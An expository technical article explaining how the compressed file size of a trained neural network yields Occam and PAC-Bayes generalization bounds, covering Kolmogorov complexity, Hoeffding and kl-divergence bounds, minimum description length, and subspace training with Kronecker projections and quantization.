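# Description length of trained neural networks as the complexity term in generalization bounds

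## What a generalization bound and a code length are

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program sets using a collection of examples. The description length, or code length, of a trained network is the number of bits in a file from which a fixed program can rebuild that network exactly. A generalization bound is an upper limit, computed from the training examples, on how badly the network will do on new examples from the same source. With high probability, a network with a short enough file does not do much worse on new data than it did in training. Generalization bounds come from statistics, and code lengths come from information theory.

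### Risk, samples and confidence

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. Researchers usually train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. A hypothesis h is a fully specified predictor, here a network with all its weights fixed that takes a photograph and returns a class. A loss scores a single prediction. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. For a language model, which outputs probabilities, the usual loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next.

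The empirical risk of h is its average loss on the sample of n examples:

R̂(h) = (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n) / n

The population risk R(h) is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls it the true risk, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) calls it the expected risk. The generalization gap is R(h) − R̂(h), where R̂(h) is the empirical risk. A limit on this gap is useful because computing the population risk exactly requires knowing the source, while computing the empirical risk does not.

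In the standard theory, "the same source" means that the examples, old and new, are independent and identically distributed. Each is drawn from one unknown distribution, and no draw influences another. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this as a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. It is easy to violate. Neighbouring frames of one video are not independent draws, and a new camera installed after training changes the distribution.

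Even when the assumption holds, the 50,000 photographs might by chance contain few of the hard cases, and the empirical risk will then understate the network's risk on new photographs. A generalization bound therefore comes with a confidence level. It has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h has a gap no larger than a specified amount", where δ is a small number chosen beforehand, such as 0.05.

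That probability is over the draw of the sample. If a hundred laboratories each collected their own 50,000 photographs from the same source, trained a network and computed a bound with δ = 0.05, on average at most five of the bounds would be false. Any single laboratory's bound is either true or false, and the 95% is not the chance that its network is good or that the next photograph gets the right label.

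The bound has to cover every hypothesis that training might have returned, because training picks h after looking at the sample. If one person, named in advance, flips a fair coin ten times, the chance of ten heads is about one in a thousand. If a thousand people do it, the chance that at least one of them gets ten heads is about 62%. Choosing a hypothesis by training is more like picking the luckiest of the thousand afterwards than naming one person in advance, so a limit that holds only for one hypothesis fixed beforehand is of little use here.

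A network can have a small gap and still be bad. One that picks among the ten classes at random is wrong about 90% of the time on both the training photographs and new ones, so its gap is close to zero.

### What zero training error leaves open

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the classic demonstration that low empirical risk does not by itself show that a network will do well on new data, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one and trained ordinary image networks on the result without changing the training settings. The labels had no relation to the pictures, so there was no pattern to learn. A small Inception network with 1,649,402 weights (about 33 for every training image) still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing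 gives. The same architecture, trained the same way on the true labels, also reached 100% on the training set and scored 85.75% on the test set.

So an empirical risk of zero came with a test error of about 14% in one case and 90% in the other. Even on ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted random labels with 95.20% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network can reproduce any labelling of n examples if it has 2n + d weights, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, far fewer than the networks in their experiments had.

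This is a problem for older bounds that depend on the capacity of a model class, meaning how well the functions an architecture can express are able to fit arbitrary data. If the class can fit anything, its capacity is so large that the bound on the gap is trivial. The architecture is also identical in the two experiments, so any measure of the architecture alone is the same for the network that generalizes and the one that doesn't. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the traditional capacity measures cannot explain why such networks generalize.

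Wilson accepts the experiment but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. A bound can depend on the particular h that training found, and then the architecture's ability to fit noise does not by itself loosen the bound. This reply is sound, but it requires a measurable property that differs between the network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels. One candidate is the length of the file needed to write the network down.

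### Codes and probabilities

A code assigns to each item on a list, its "words", a string of 0s and 1s. The words can be letters, sentences or whole neural networks. In a prefix code no codeword is the beginning of another, as in this code for four words:

| Word | Codeword | Length L (bits) | 2^(−L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| C | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| D | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

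A decoder that receives 110010 can decode the first three bits, 110, as C immediately, because no other codeword starts with 110. It then decodes 0 as A and 10 as B, so the codewords need no commas between them. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives a code that lacks this property, in which a is 0, b is 10 and c is 01. Each codeword is unambiguous alone, but the string 010 could be a followed by b, or c followed by a.

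Short codewords are a scarce resource. The Kraft inequality makes this exact: a prefix code with lengths L₁, L₂, … exists if and only if

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + … ≤ 1

*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves the inequality with a picture. It assigns each codeword the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansions begin with that codeword. The codeword 0 gets the left half, 10 gets the next quarter, and 110 and 111 get an eighth each. In a prefix code these intervals never overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1. Conversely, given codeword lengths that satisfy the inequality, one can cut the corresponding intervals off the line one after another and read the codewords from them. The four codewords above fill the line. Shortening C to two bits would raise the sum to 9/8, so no prefix code has those lengths.

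The last column of the table can serve as a probability distribution. Any prefix code gives each word the weight P = 2^(−L). If the weights add up to less than 1, part of the line is unused. Conversely, any distribution P gives a prefix code with lengths log₂(1/P), rounded up to a whole number. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) therefore treats code lengths and probability weights as interchangeable up to rounding. Grünwald stresses that a person can use a code without believing that the words occur with the corresponding probabilities.

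If the words do occur with those probabilities, the average length is

½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits

against 2 bits for the plain code 00, 01, 10, 11. The sum of P·log₂(1/P) over all words is the entropy of P, and no prefix code has a smaller average. A code built for the wrong distribution costs extra. If the four words are in fact equally likely, the code in the table averages 2.25 bits where 2 would do. The wasted quarter of a bit is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

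File sizes are measured in bits, while formulas in learning theory mostly use natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat. One bit is ln 2, or about 0.693, nats, so the 1.75 bits above are about 1.21 nats. Confusing the two units changes a complexity term by a factor of about 1.44, which is enough to invalidate a comparison between two published bounds.

Much of the later argument relies on another consequence of the Kraft inequality, which is that under any given code, most strings do not compress. Grünwald shows by counting that a code can shorten fewer than one in a million strings of a given length by more than 20 bits. But once somebody has seen a string, they can design a code that gives it the codeword 1, so a short description is remarkable only if the code was fixed before the string was seen.

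### The shortest description

The most flexible choice of code is a general-purpose programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and halts. The version used here also requires the programs to form a prefix code, which makes the complexity slightly larger. A one-line program can print a 10,000-bit string that repeats 0001, but the shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has to contain the results themselves. Switching languages changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, though for short strings that constant can dominate the complexity.

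The idea grew out of a theory of prediction. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) based the prior probability of each sequence of symbols on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine (an idealized general-purpose computer) produce it. Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently arrived at the same notion of complexity within a few years.

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) gives the proof, which runs roughly as follows. If such a program existed, we could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity is at least m. This second program consists of fixed text plus the number m, which takes about log₂ m bits to write. For large m, it is far shorter than m bits, yet it prints a string that no program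 shorter than m bits can print, which is a contradiction.

The length of any program that prints the string is an upper bound on the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Vitányi describes a procedure that runs every program up to a certain length for t steps, notes the shortest one that has printed the string and halted, then raises t and repeats. The estimate never rises, and it eventually reaches the true value. Nobody can tell in general when it has done so, because a shorter program may still be running. No comparable procedure approaches the true value from below.

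The size of any file that can rebuild a neural network is an upper limit on the network's complexity, and Wilson uses the size of the stored model as such a limit. A better compressor can only lower this limit. A large file doesn't prove that the network is complex, because a smaller file that rebuilds it may exist.

### Bits for the model, bits for the data

Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, turned description length into a working method for time series: pick the model that lets you write down the observed sequence in the fewest digits, and you get both the number of parameters and their values. This is the minimum description length principle. In its simplest form it uses a two-part code and selects the hypothesis h that minimizes

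L(h) + L(D | h)

where L(h) is the number of bits in the description of h and L(D | h) is the number of bits for the data D once the receiver has h. A curve that wiggles through every data point makes the second term tiny and the first one large. A straight line may do the opposite.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, explain this for a classifier. Alice and Bob both have the photographs, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob. If both have a network that gives probability p to the correct label of a photograph, sending that label takes log₂(1/p) bits (arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, gets very near this total for a whole sequence). Added up over the data set, this is the logarithmic loss that most classifiers minimize in training, so ordinary training already shortens the second part. The difficulty is the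 first part, because Bob doesn't have the network and Alice must describe it to him.

Alice can send the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels without a network by using log₂ 10 bits for each, or about 166,000 bits in all. If she instead uses a trained network with a million weights to describe the labels, and stores the weights in the usual way at 32 bits each, the weights alone take 32 million bits, roughly 200 times as many.

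But counting bits this way does distinguish the two networks in the random-label experiment. Random labels do not compress, so they take about 166,000 bits under any code fixed before they are drawn. A network that reproduces all of them leaves almost nothing for the second part of the code, so its own file must be at least about 166,000 bits long and in effect contain the labels. True labels impose no such minimum. Blier and Ollivier found a code that sends the true CIFAR-10 labels, model included, in less than a third of that length.

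In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp (1993) proposed that a network generalizes well if its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs for the training cases, and they penalized the information in the weights during training. Networks of ordinary size come nowhere near meeting this criterion when each weight is counted as 32 bits. Experiments are needed to tell whether they also fail it under a more efficient code.

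A generalization bound uses only the first part, L(h), and combines it with the empirical risk. The choice of code for h therefore matters, but the theory gives limited guidance on it. Grünwald notes that once h is given, there is really only one sensible code for the data, whereas the same hypothesis can be long under one code for hypotheses and short under another. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that because which individual models count as simple depends on the encoding, there is little prospect of a robust theorem linking that kind of simplicity to generalization. They suspect that the word "simplicity" is being used where a theorem is needed.

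This objection seems right against the claim that well-trained networks are simple in some absolute sense, but a generalization guarantee doesn't require absolute simplicity. Wilson states a theorem in which the bound on each network's gap depends on a weight P(h). These weights can come from any code that was fixed without reference to the sample. If the code is badly chosen, the bound still holds but is too loose to be useful.

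## How a code length becomes the term log 1/P(h)

The theorem that uses weights P(h) to bound the generalization gap has a short proof, which needs one inequality about averages and one rule for adding up probabilities. Logarithms below are natural (written ln) unless a subscript gives the base.

### One network fixed in advance

Suppose somebody picks a network h before anyone draws the sample. Its n losses are then independent of one another, and each lies in a range of width Δ, with Δ = 1 for the 0-1 loss. Hoeffding's inequality, a classical result about averages of bounded independent quantities, limits the chance that the empirical risk falls below the population risk by t or more:

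Pr[ R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t ] ≤ exp(−2nt² / Δ²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives a margin of Δ·√( ln(1/δ) / 2n ). With 60,000 examples, 0-1 loss and δ = 0.05, the margin is half a percentage point.

This margin doesn't apply to a trained network, as *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) explains. Training used the whole sample to choose h, so every loss in the average depends on all the examples, and the losses are no longer independent. But Hoeffding's inequality still applies to each candidate network taken by itself, and a bound that holds for all candidates at once also holds for the one training returns.

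### Dividing up the failure probability

By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With M candidate networks, we can therefore keep the total failure probability at most δ by allowing each network δ/M, which changes ln(1/δ) in the margin to ln M + ln(1/δ). *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) attributes the extra ln M to having to learn which of the M predictors is best.

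Equal shares are wasteful when M is astronomically large and only a few candidates are plausible. So give each h a weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of δ·P(h). The margin t(h) now differs from network to network. It solves

exp(−2n·t(h)² / Δ²) = δ·P(h)

and taking logarithms gives

t(h) = Δ·√( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n )

The chance that any network at all exceeds its own margin is at most the sum of δ·P(h) over all h, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

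R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ·√( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n )

Lotfi and colleagues prove this for a finite set of networks, which covers any network a computer can store. In *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, McAllester (2013) works with any countable set and calls results of this type Occam bounds.

As a small example, let the four codewords of the earlier table (1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long) stand for four networks, with n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and 0-1 loss:

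| Network | P(h) | Failure allowance δ·P(h) | Margin t(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2.5% | 4.3 points |
| B | 1/4 | 1.25% | 4.7 points |
| C | 1/8 | 0.625% | 5.0 points |
| D | 1/8 | 0.625% | 5.0 points |

With equal shares, all four networks would have the same margin as B, 4.7 points. The unequal shares make the guarantee a little better for A and a little worse for C and D.

The proof does not require the learner's weights P(h) to be accurate. McAllester stresses that the theory assumes no relationship between these weights and the way nature produces examples. A Bayesian prior, by contrast, is part of a joint model of hypotheses and examples.

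### From a code length to P(h)

All the proof asks of the weights is that they add up to at most 1. By the Kraft inequality, anyone who has fixed a prefix code for networks can therefore set P(h) = 2^(−L(h)). Then ln 1/P(h) = L(h)·ln 2, the code length in nats, and the bound becomes

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ·√( (L(h)·ln 2 + ln 1/δ) / 2n )

Here L(h) has to include the few bits that mark where the file ends.

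Papers on neural networks often reach the same formula through a more ambitious prior. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, use it for image classifiers. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use it for language models that decide whether another model's output is safe. This Solomonoff prior is

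P(h) = 2^(−K(h|A)) / Z

where K(h|A) is the Kolmogorov complexity of h for programs that have the decoder A as an input, and Z is the sum of 2^(−K(h|A)) over all h.

The bound doesn't need the exact value of either. By Kraft, Z is at most 1, so dividing by it can only raise P(h), and K is at most L(h). Therefore

ln 1/P(h) = K(h|A)·ln 2 + ln Z ≤ K(h|A)·ln 2 ≤ L(h)·ln 2

Both inequalities replace ln 1/P(h) with something larger, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid. The resulting value is the same as with P(h) = 2^(−L(h)), so the Solomonoff prior doesn't tighten the bound in practice.

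### Why the prior has to come before the sample

Suppose we train the network first and then choose P so that P(h) = 1 for the network we got. The term ln 1/P(h) is then zero. For the Inception network that memorized 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels, the formula would give an error of at most 0 + √( ln 20 / 100,000 ), or about 0.5%, but that network got about 90% of the test images wrong.

If P depends on the sample, the proof fails where it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a fixed network exceeds a fixed margin. The margin t(h) then also depends on the sample, and it is smallest for the network that fits that sample. The chance of exceeding it is no longer bounded by δ·P(h), so summing over networks no longer gives a valid bound. The same error occurs in coding when someone sees the string before choosing the code and then gives that string the codeword 1.

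Lamb and colleagues point out that the prior and the decoder must be independent of the sample used in the bound, but may depend on the distribution that produced it. A model that someone else trained earlier on similar data can therefore be part of the decoder. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) also split a data set in two, build the prior from one part, and compute both the empirical risk and the bound on the other. The bound is still valid, but n is then only the number of examples in the second part.

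No comparable restriction applies to the choice of h. The inequality holds for all networks simultaneously, so one can train on the full sample with any algorithm, stop at any point and pick the best of many runs, as long as the final network's file contains everything the decoder needs to rebuild it.

### The same term in a PAC-Bayes bound

Much of this literature states its results as PAC-Bayes bounds, which cover a randomized predictor. For each prediction, it draws a network from a distribution Q that may depend on the sample. The complexity term is

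KL(Q‖P) = sum over g of Q(g)·ln( Q(g) / P(g) )

If Q puts all its mass on a single network h, the randomized predictor is just h. Every term with g ≠ h is zero, and the remaining one is 1·ln(1/P(h)), so KL(Q‖P) = ln 1/P(h). This agrees with the coding meaning of KL divergence. Identifying h takes no bits with a code built for "always h" and log₂ 1/P(h) bits with a code built for P, and the difference is the KL divergence in bits.

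Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used this identity to turn the size of a compressed network into a generalization bound. They note that a simple weighted union bound would give the same result, but they kept the PAC-Bayes form because a spread-out Q can save bits when small changes to the weights don't matter. Van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, describes the main innovation of one family of these bounds as a continuous version of the union bound.

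If P is a continuous distribution over real-valued weights, every individual network has probability zero, so ln 1/P(h) is infinite and the bound is useless for a single network. Quantizing the weights leaves only finitely many networks, so P can give each one a positive probability.

According to *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021), the standard PAC-Bayes bound with all the posterior mass on one network is looser than the corresponding Occam bound, because it adds ln(2√n) to the complexity. At n = 60,000 that is 6.2 nats, or about nine bits, which is negligible for a file of thousands of bits but matters for a file of a hundred.

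### Tighter bounds when the training error is low

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the losses, so it must hold for the largest variance that range permits. A 0-1 loss with mean p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.01. The error count of a network that rarely errs therefore fluctuates much less than Hoeffding's inequality allows for.

A sharper inequality measures the distance between two error rates q and p by the KL divergence between two biased coins:

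kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

For one network fixed in advance, kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) is at most ln(1/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ, on the side that matters here, where the population risk is the larger of the two. Dividing up δ exactly as before gives, for all h at once,

kl( R̂(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / n

The bound on R(h) is the largest value that satisfies this, and a computer finds it by repeated halving of an interval. The PAC-Bayes version, with its small extra term, is the Seeger-Langford bound. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a set of lecture notes, explains how the two inequalities relate. Since kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)², replacing kl by that smaller quantity gives back Hoeffding's bound, so the kl form is never looser. A second estimate, with ε for the right-hand side above, is

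R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( 2·R̂(h)·ε ) + 2ε

When the empirical risk is near zero, the square root term becomes negligible and the gap shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. The estimate only approximates the kl bound, which at zero training error is exactly 1 − e^(−ε), about half the estimate when ε is small.

Here is the difference for ε = 0.02, the value at which Hoeffding's bound allows a gap of 10 points:

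| Training error | Gap, Hoeffding | Gap, kl form |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 10.0 points | 3.4 points |
| 10% | 10.0 points | 7.0 points |
| 30% | 10.0 points | 9.6 points |
| 50% | 10.0 points | 9.9 points |

Many papers use a bound due to Catoni instead. Lamb and colleagues state it in a form that comes from Rodríguez-Gálvez and Thobaben (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*. For losses between 0 and 1 and a single network h, with probability at least 1 − δ,

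R(h) ≤ min over λ > 0 of [ 1 − exp( −(λ·R̂(h) + ln 1/P(h) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)) / n ) ] / [ 1 − exp(−λ/n) ]

The minimum over λ is strictly an infimum, since the best λ can be infinite. The older version of Catoni's bound holds for one λ fixed beforehand, so searching for the best λ loosens the bound. This version holds for all λ simultaneously, so the search adds nothing to it. Lamb and colleagues show that minimizing this version over λ gives exactly the same number as solving the Seeger-Langford bound, with the same small extra term, for R(h).

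The minus signs in the exponents are worth checking in any copy of the formula, because with plus signs the right-hand side would go to zero as λ grows for every network that gets at least one example right.

How much this matters in practice depends on the training error. Across their safety classifiers, Lamb and colleagues found the Hoeffding-type bounds looser than the Catoni form by about 0.015 on average. Two other published bounds, one closely related to the estimate with 2ε above, were looser by about 0.069. A bound designed for low error can be looser than Hoeffding's when the file is long relative to the sample, because at zero training error 2ε exceeds Hoeffding's √(ε/2) once ε passes 1/8. The exact kl form doesn't have this problem.

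The kl form can be loose for losses that take values between 0 and 1, because it treats each loss as a coin flip with the same mean. The lecture notes give the extreme case of a loss that always equals 1/2. This loss has no variance, yet the kl inequality allows for the fluctuations of a fair coin. The problem doesn't arise for the 0-1 loss.

### How many bits a gap allows

Solving Hoeffding's version for the code length shows how long a file may be if the gap is to stay below g:

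L(h) = ( 2n·g² − ln 1/δ ) / ln 2

Take n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and the 0-1 loss. A gap of 10 points allows (1,200 − 3.0)/0.693, or about 1,727 bits. That is 216 bytes, less than the text of this paragraph. The kl form at zero training error is more generous:

| Gap | Bits allowed, Hoeffding | Bits allowed, kl form at zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 13 | 866 |
| 5 points | 428 | 4,436 |
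| 10 points | 1,727 | 9,116 |
| 20 points | 6,921 | 19,311 |
| 50 points | 43,277 | 59,996 |
| 90 points | 140,226 | 199,311 |

A network with 60,000 weights is small by modern standards. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, McAllester's example of a uniform prior over all such settings gives ln 1/P(h) = 32 · 60,000 · ln 2, or 1.33 million nats. Hoeffding's formula then gives a gap of 3.33, or 333 percentage points, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Even one bit per weight would give 59 points. To reach 10 points, the file could contain only one bit for every 35 weights.

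Raising the confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million reduces the allowed code length by less than 16 bits, a comparatively small amount. For the same gap, the allowance grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples. Under Hoeffding's bound, halving the gap g cuts the allowance to about a quarter.

In the last row of the table, the kl bound at zero training error reaches 90% at 199,311 bits. That bound is vacuous, because random guessing among ten equally common classes is also wrong 90% of the time. Listing 60,000 ten-way labels without any network takes almost the same length, 199,316 bits. The bound is therefore useful only if the file is shorter than a plain list of the labels it reproduces, which a network that has stored random labels cannot achieve. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) observed this on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, where every network they tried had an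 error bound of 100%.

### Why minimizing the two-part code is a different goal

Rissanen's principle and the bound both favor a short file and a good fit, but they give the two different relative weights. With two classes and a training error of 10%, removing one mistake shortens the second part of the two-part code by about 3.2 bits, which justifies adding up to that many bits to the file. Under Hoeffding's bound, with a gap of 10 percentage points between the training error and the bound, removing the same mistake justifies adding only about 0.6 bits, and under the kl form about 0.9. Someone minimizing the two-part code will therefore accept a longer file for a slightly better fit than someone minimizing the bound.

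In *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, Zhu and Srebro (2025) analyze how much harm this can do. They multiply L(h) by a factor λ (unrelated to Catoni's) and study the error of the selected predictor as the sample grows. The two-part code has λ = 1, while minimizing an Occam bound of Hoeffding's type corresponds roughly to λ = √n. The error approaches that of the best predictor with a short description when λ is near √n, but may not when λ = 1.

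In a numerical example of their construction, one predictor has a 3-bit description and is wrong 10% of the time. It is followed by an endless list of worse predictors, each wrong 25% of the time, with mistakes independent of the others'. Given 1,000 examples, one of the worse predictors will almost certainly fit every label by luck and appear early enough in the list to be named in about 440 bits. Describing the good predictor and correcting its about 100 mistakes takes about 470 bits, so the two-part code is shorter for the lucky predictor, even though its true error is 25%. Hoeffding's bound at δ = 0.05 is about 15% for the good predictor and 39% for the lucky one, so minimizing the bound selects the good predictor.

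Grünwald and Langford (2004), in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, had already proved that the two-part code can fail in this way. Zhu and Srebro found the exact worst case. If the good predictor has error p, the selected predictor's limiting error can come arbitrarily close to 1 − 2^(−H(p)), where H(p) = p·log₂(1/p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1/(1 − p)) is the entropy of a coin with bias p. For p = 10%, this limit is 27.8%. The upper limit follows from the kl bound. A total code of T bits for n examples implies an error of at most about 1 − 2^(−T/n), and the selected predictor's total code is at most as long as the good predictor's, which is about n·H(p) bits for large n.

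These are worst cases over all priors and all sources of data. If the good predictor's mistakes come only from random label noise unrelated to the input, the two-part code eventually reaches the best error, but with no guarantee of how soon. Zhu and Srebro also show that a larger λ isn't always safer. If λ grows in proportion to n, with a large enough constant, the selected predictor can be nearly as bad as guessing, because fit to the data has little effect on which predictor is selected.

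The two criteria also lead to different choices among real networks. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) varied the width of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and computed the total code length and the bound. The shortest total code, which includes the network, reduced the training labels from 20.3 KB to 8.6 KB. It came from a wider network than the one with the tightest bound, which had only slightly more weights than there were training images.

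## Encoding a trained network as a seed plus arithmetic-coded weights

A gap of 10 points on 60,000 examples leaves room for a file of a few thousand bits. Storing every weight of an ordinary network, even at one bit each, takes far more than that. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) therefore let training choose only a few thousand numbers, and a random number generator supplies the rest. Their procedure for building the file consists of the first four steps below, and the fifth is an added check:

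1. Fix a seed, which generates the N starting weights θ₀ and a matrix P with N rows and d columns.
2. Train only a list w of d numbers, with the network's weights set to θ = θ₀ + Pw.
3. Round each number in w to one of k levels, and continue training so that the network adapts to the rounding.
4. Write down the level of each number with arithmetic coding.
5. Decode the file and check that the same network comes back.

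A computer's random number generator is deterministic, so a decoder that has the generator and the seed can rebuild millions of random-looking numbers exactly. The file can therefore store the seed in place of the random initial weights θ₀ and the random matrix P. P is much larger than the network, with 44 million entries when N = 44,426 and d = 1,000.

Lotfi and colleagues treat the seed as part of the decoder, so it adds no bits to the description length, provided that nobody picks it by trying many seeds on the sample.

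### Training d numbers instead of N

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li et al., 2018) introduced this kind of training. The columns of P are d random directions in the N-dimensional space of weights, and the entries of w are the distances to move along them. Training starts at w = 0, where the network's weights are θ₀. At each step the program computes the gradient for all N weights as usual, multiplies it by the transpose of P to get the gradient for w, and updates w. The columns have length 1, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a step in w moves the weights by about the same distance.

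A random subspace with so few dimensions can contain a good network because good networks are plentiful. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost surely misses a given line but hits a given plane. In N dimensions, a random flat subspace of dimension d almost surely meets a flat set of solutions of dimension s if d + s is at least N. Li and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 weights, of which the first hundred must add up to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. These ten constraints leave a 990-dimensional set of solutions, and training in random subspaces first succeeded at d = 10.

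The solutions of a real network don't form a flat set, so its d has to come from experiment. Li and colleagues raised d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training, and they call that value the intrinsic dimension. Some of their results, with MNIST standing for a data set of handwritten digits:

| Task | Network | N | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
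| MNIST | convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, pixels shuffled | convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| MNIST, random labels | fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet | convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

For random labels, the threshold refers to training accuracy because test accuracy stays at chance. The network in that row needs only about 750 dimensions for the true labels, but about 250 times as many to memorize random ones.

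Network size matters much less. Among 20 fully connected networks on MNIST, the number of parameters N varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. On CIFAR-10, Lotfi and colleagues found that the compressed size still grew slowly with network width.

The 90% threshold is lenient. On MNIST it means an accuracy of about 90%, which is poor for that task, and Li and colleagues report that fully matching a well-tuned network can take nearly N dimensions. They also found, over three runs per setting, that the choice of random projection hardly changed the quality of the solution, so there is little to gain from searching over seeds.

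*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest dimension at which a random flat subspace meets the set of solutions with probability one. The paper derives narrow bounds on it for a two-layer "student" network that has to reproduce a smaller "teacher" network, given unlimited data. A student with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units has 1,200 weights. If the teacher has 20 hidden units, the intrinsic dimension lies between 260 and 320. Training on 15,000 examples also succeeded with a subspace dimension in that range. With 30 or 50 inputs, training needed more dimensions than the theoretical upper bound. Araya and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent failing to find a solution that the subspace contains.

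Li and colleagues used the method to compress a fully connected MNIST network from about 800 kB to about 3 kB, because the file holds only two seeds and 750 32-bit numbers. But those numbers take 24,000 bits, for which Hoeffding's bound allows a generalization gap of 37 percentage points at n = 60,000. The next saving has to come from using fewer than 32 bits per number.

### Building P from two small matrices

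P takes up no space in the file, but the computer has to multiply by it at every training step. For N = 1,000,000 and d = 10,000, P has 10 billion entries, or 40 GB at 32 bits each. With a dense P and a network of 62,006 weights, Li and colleagues could not raise d above 1,000, so they turned to sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero, and to Fastfood, a method that multiplies by a random matrix without storing it.

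Lotfi and colleagues use a Kronecker product instead. The Kronecker product of matrices A and B replaces each entry of A with that entry times B. If A is the single column (1, 2) and B is the single column (3, 4), the product is the column (3, 4, 6, 8). If P has N rows and d columns, A and B each need only √N rows and √d columns. For the P in the example above, A and B each have 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and together they take 0.8 MB.

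The program never has to write out P. It arranges the 10,000 entries of w in a square table W with 100 rows and computes B·W·Aᵀ, where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. The result is a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, which are the million entries of Pw. This takes about 110 million multiplications instead of 10 billion. (Lotfi and colleagues give the cost as order √(Nd), but that is the size of one factor. No method can produce N outputs in fewer than N steps.)

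If A and B each have perpendicular columns of length 1, then so does P. Random factors satisfy this condition approximately. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) satisfy it exactly by orthogonalizing both factors first.

A matrix made from 200,000 random numbers is much less random than one made from 10 billion, so the subspace it defines might have been less likely to contain a good network. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) tested this by adapting an ImageNet network to CIFAR-10 with dense, sparse and Kronecker projections, which performed almost identically across a range of subspace dimensions d. When training from scratch, they got better results by adding a second random projection that changes only the normalization layers and the final layer.

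### Rounding to learned levels

Quantization replaces each entry of w with the nearest of k levels, c₁ to c_k. The file stores the list of levels, called the codebook, and an index between 1 and k for each entry. Learned levels can be placed at values that suit the network, though evenly spaced levels would be simpler.

Rounding all d entries after training would disturb every weight in the network, so Lotfi and colleagues continue training with the rounding in place, a method called quantization-aware training. But a tiny change in an entry usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere, and training with that gradient would stop.

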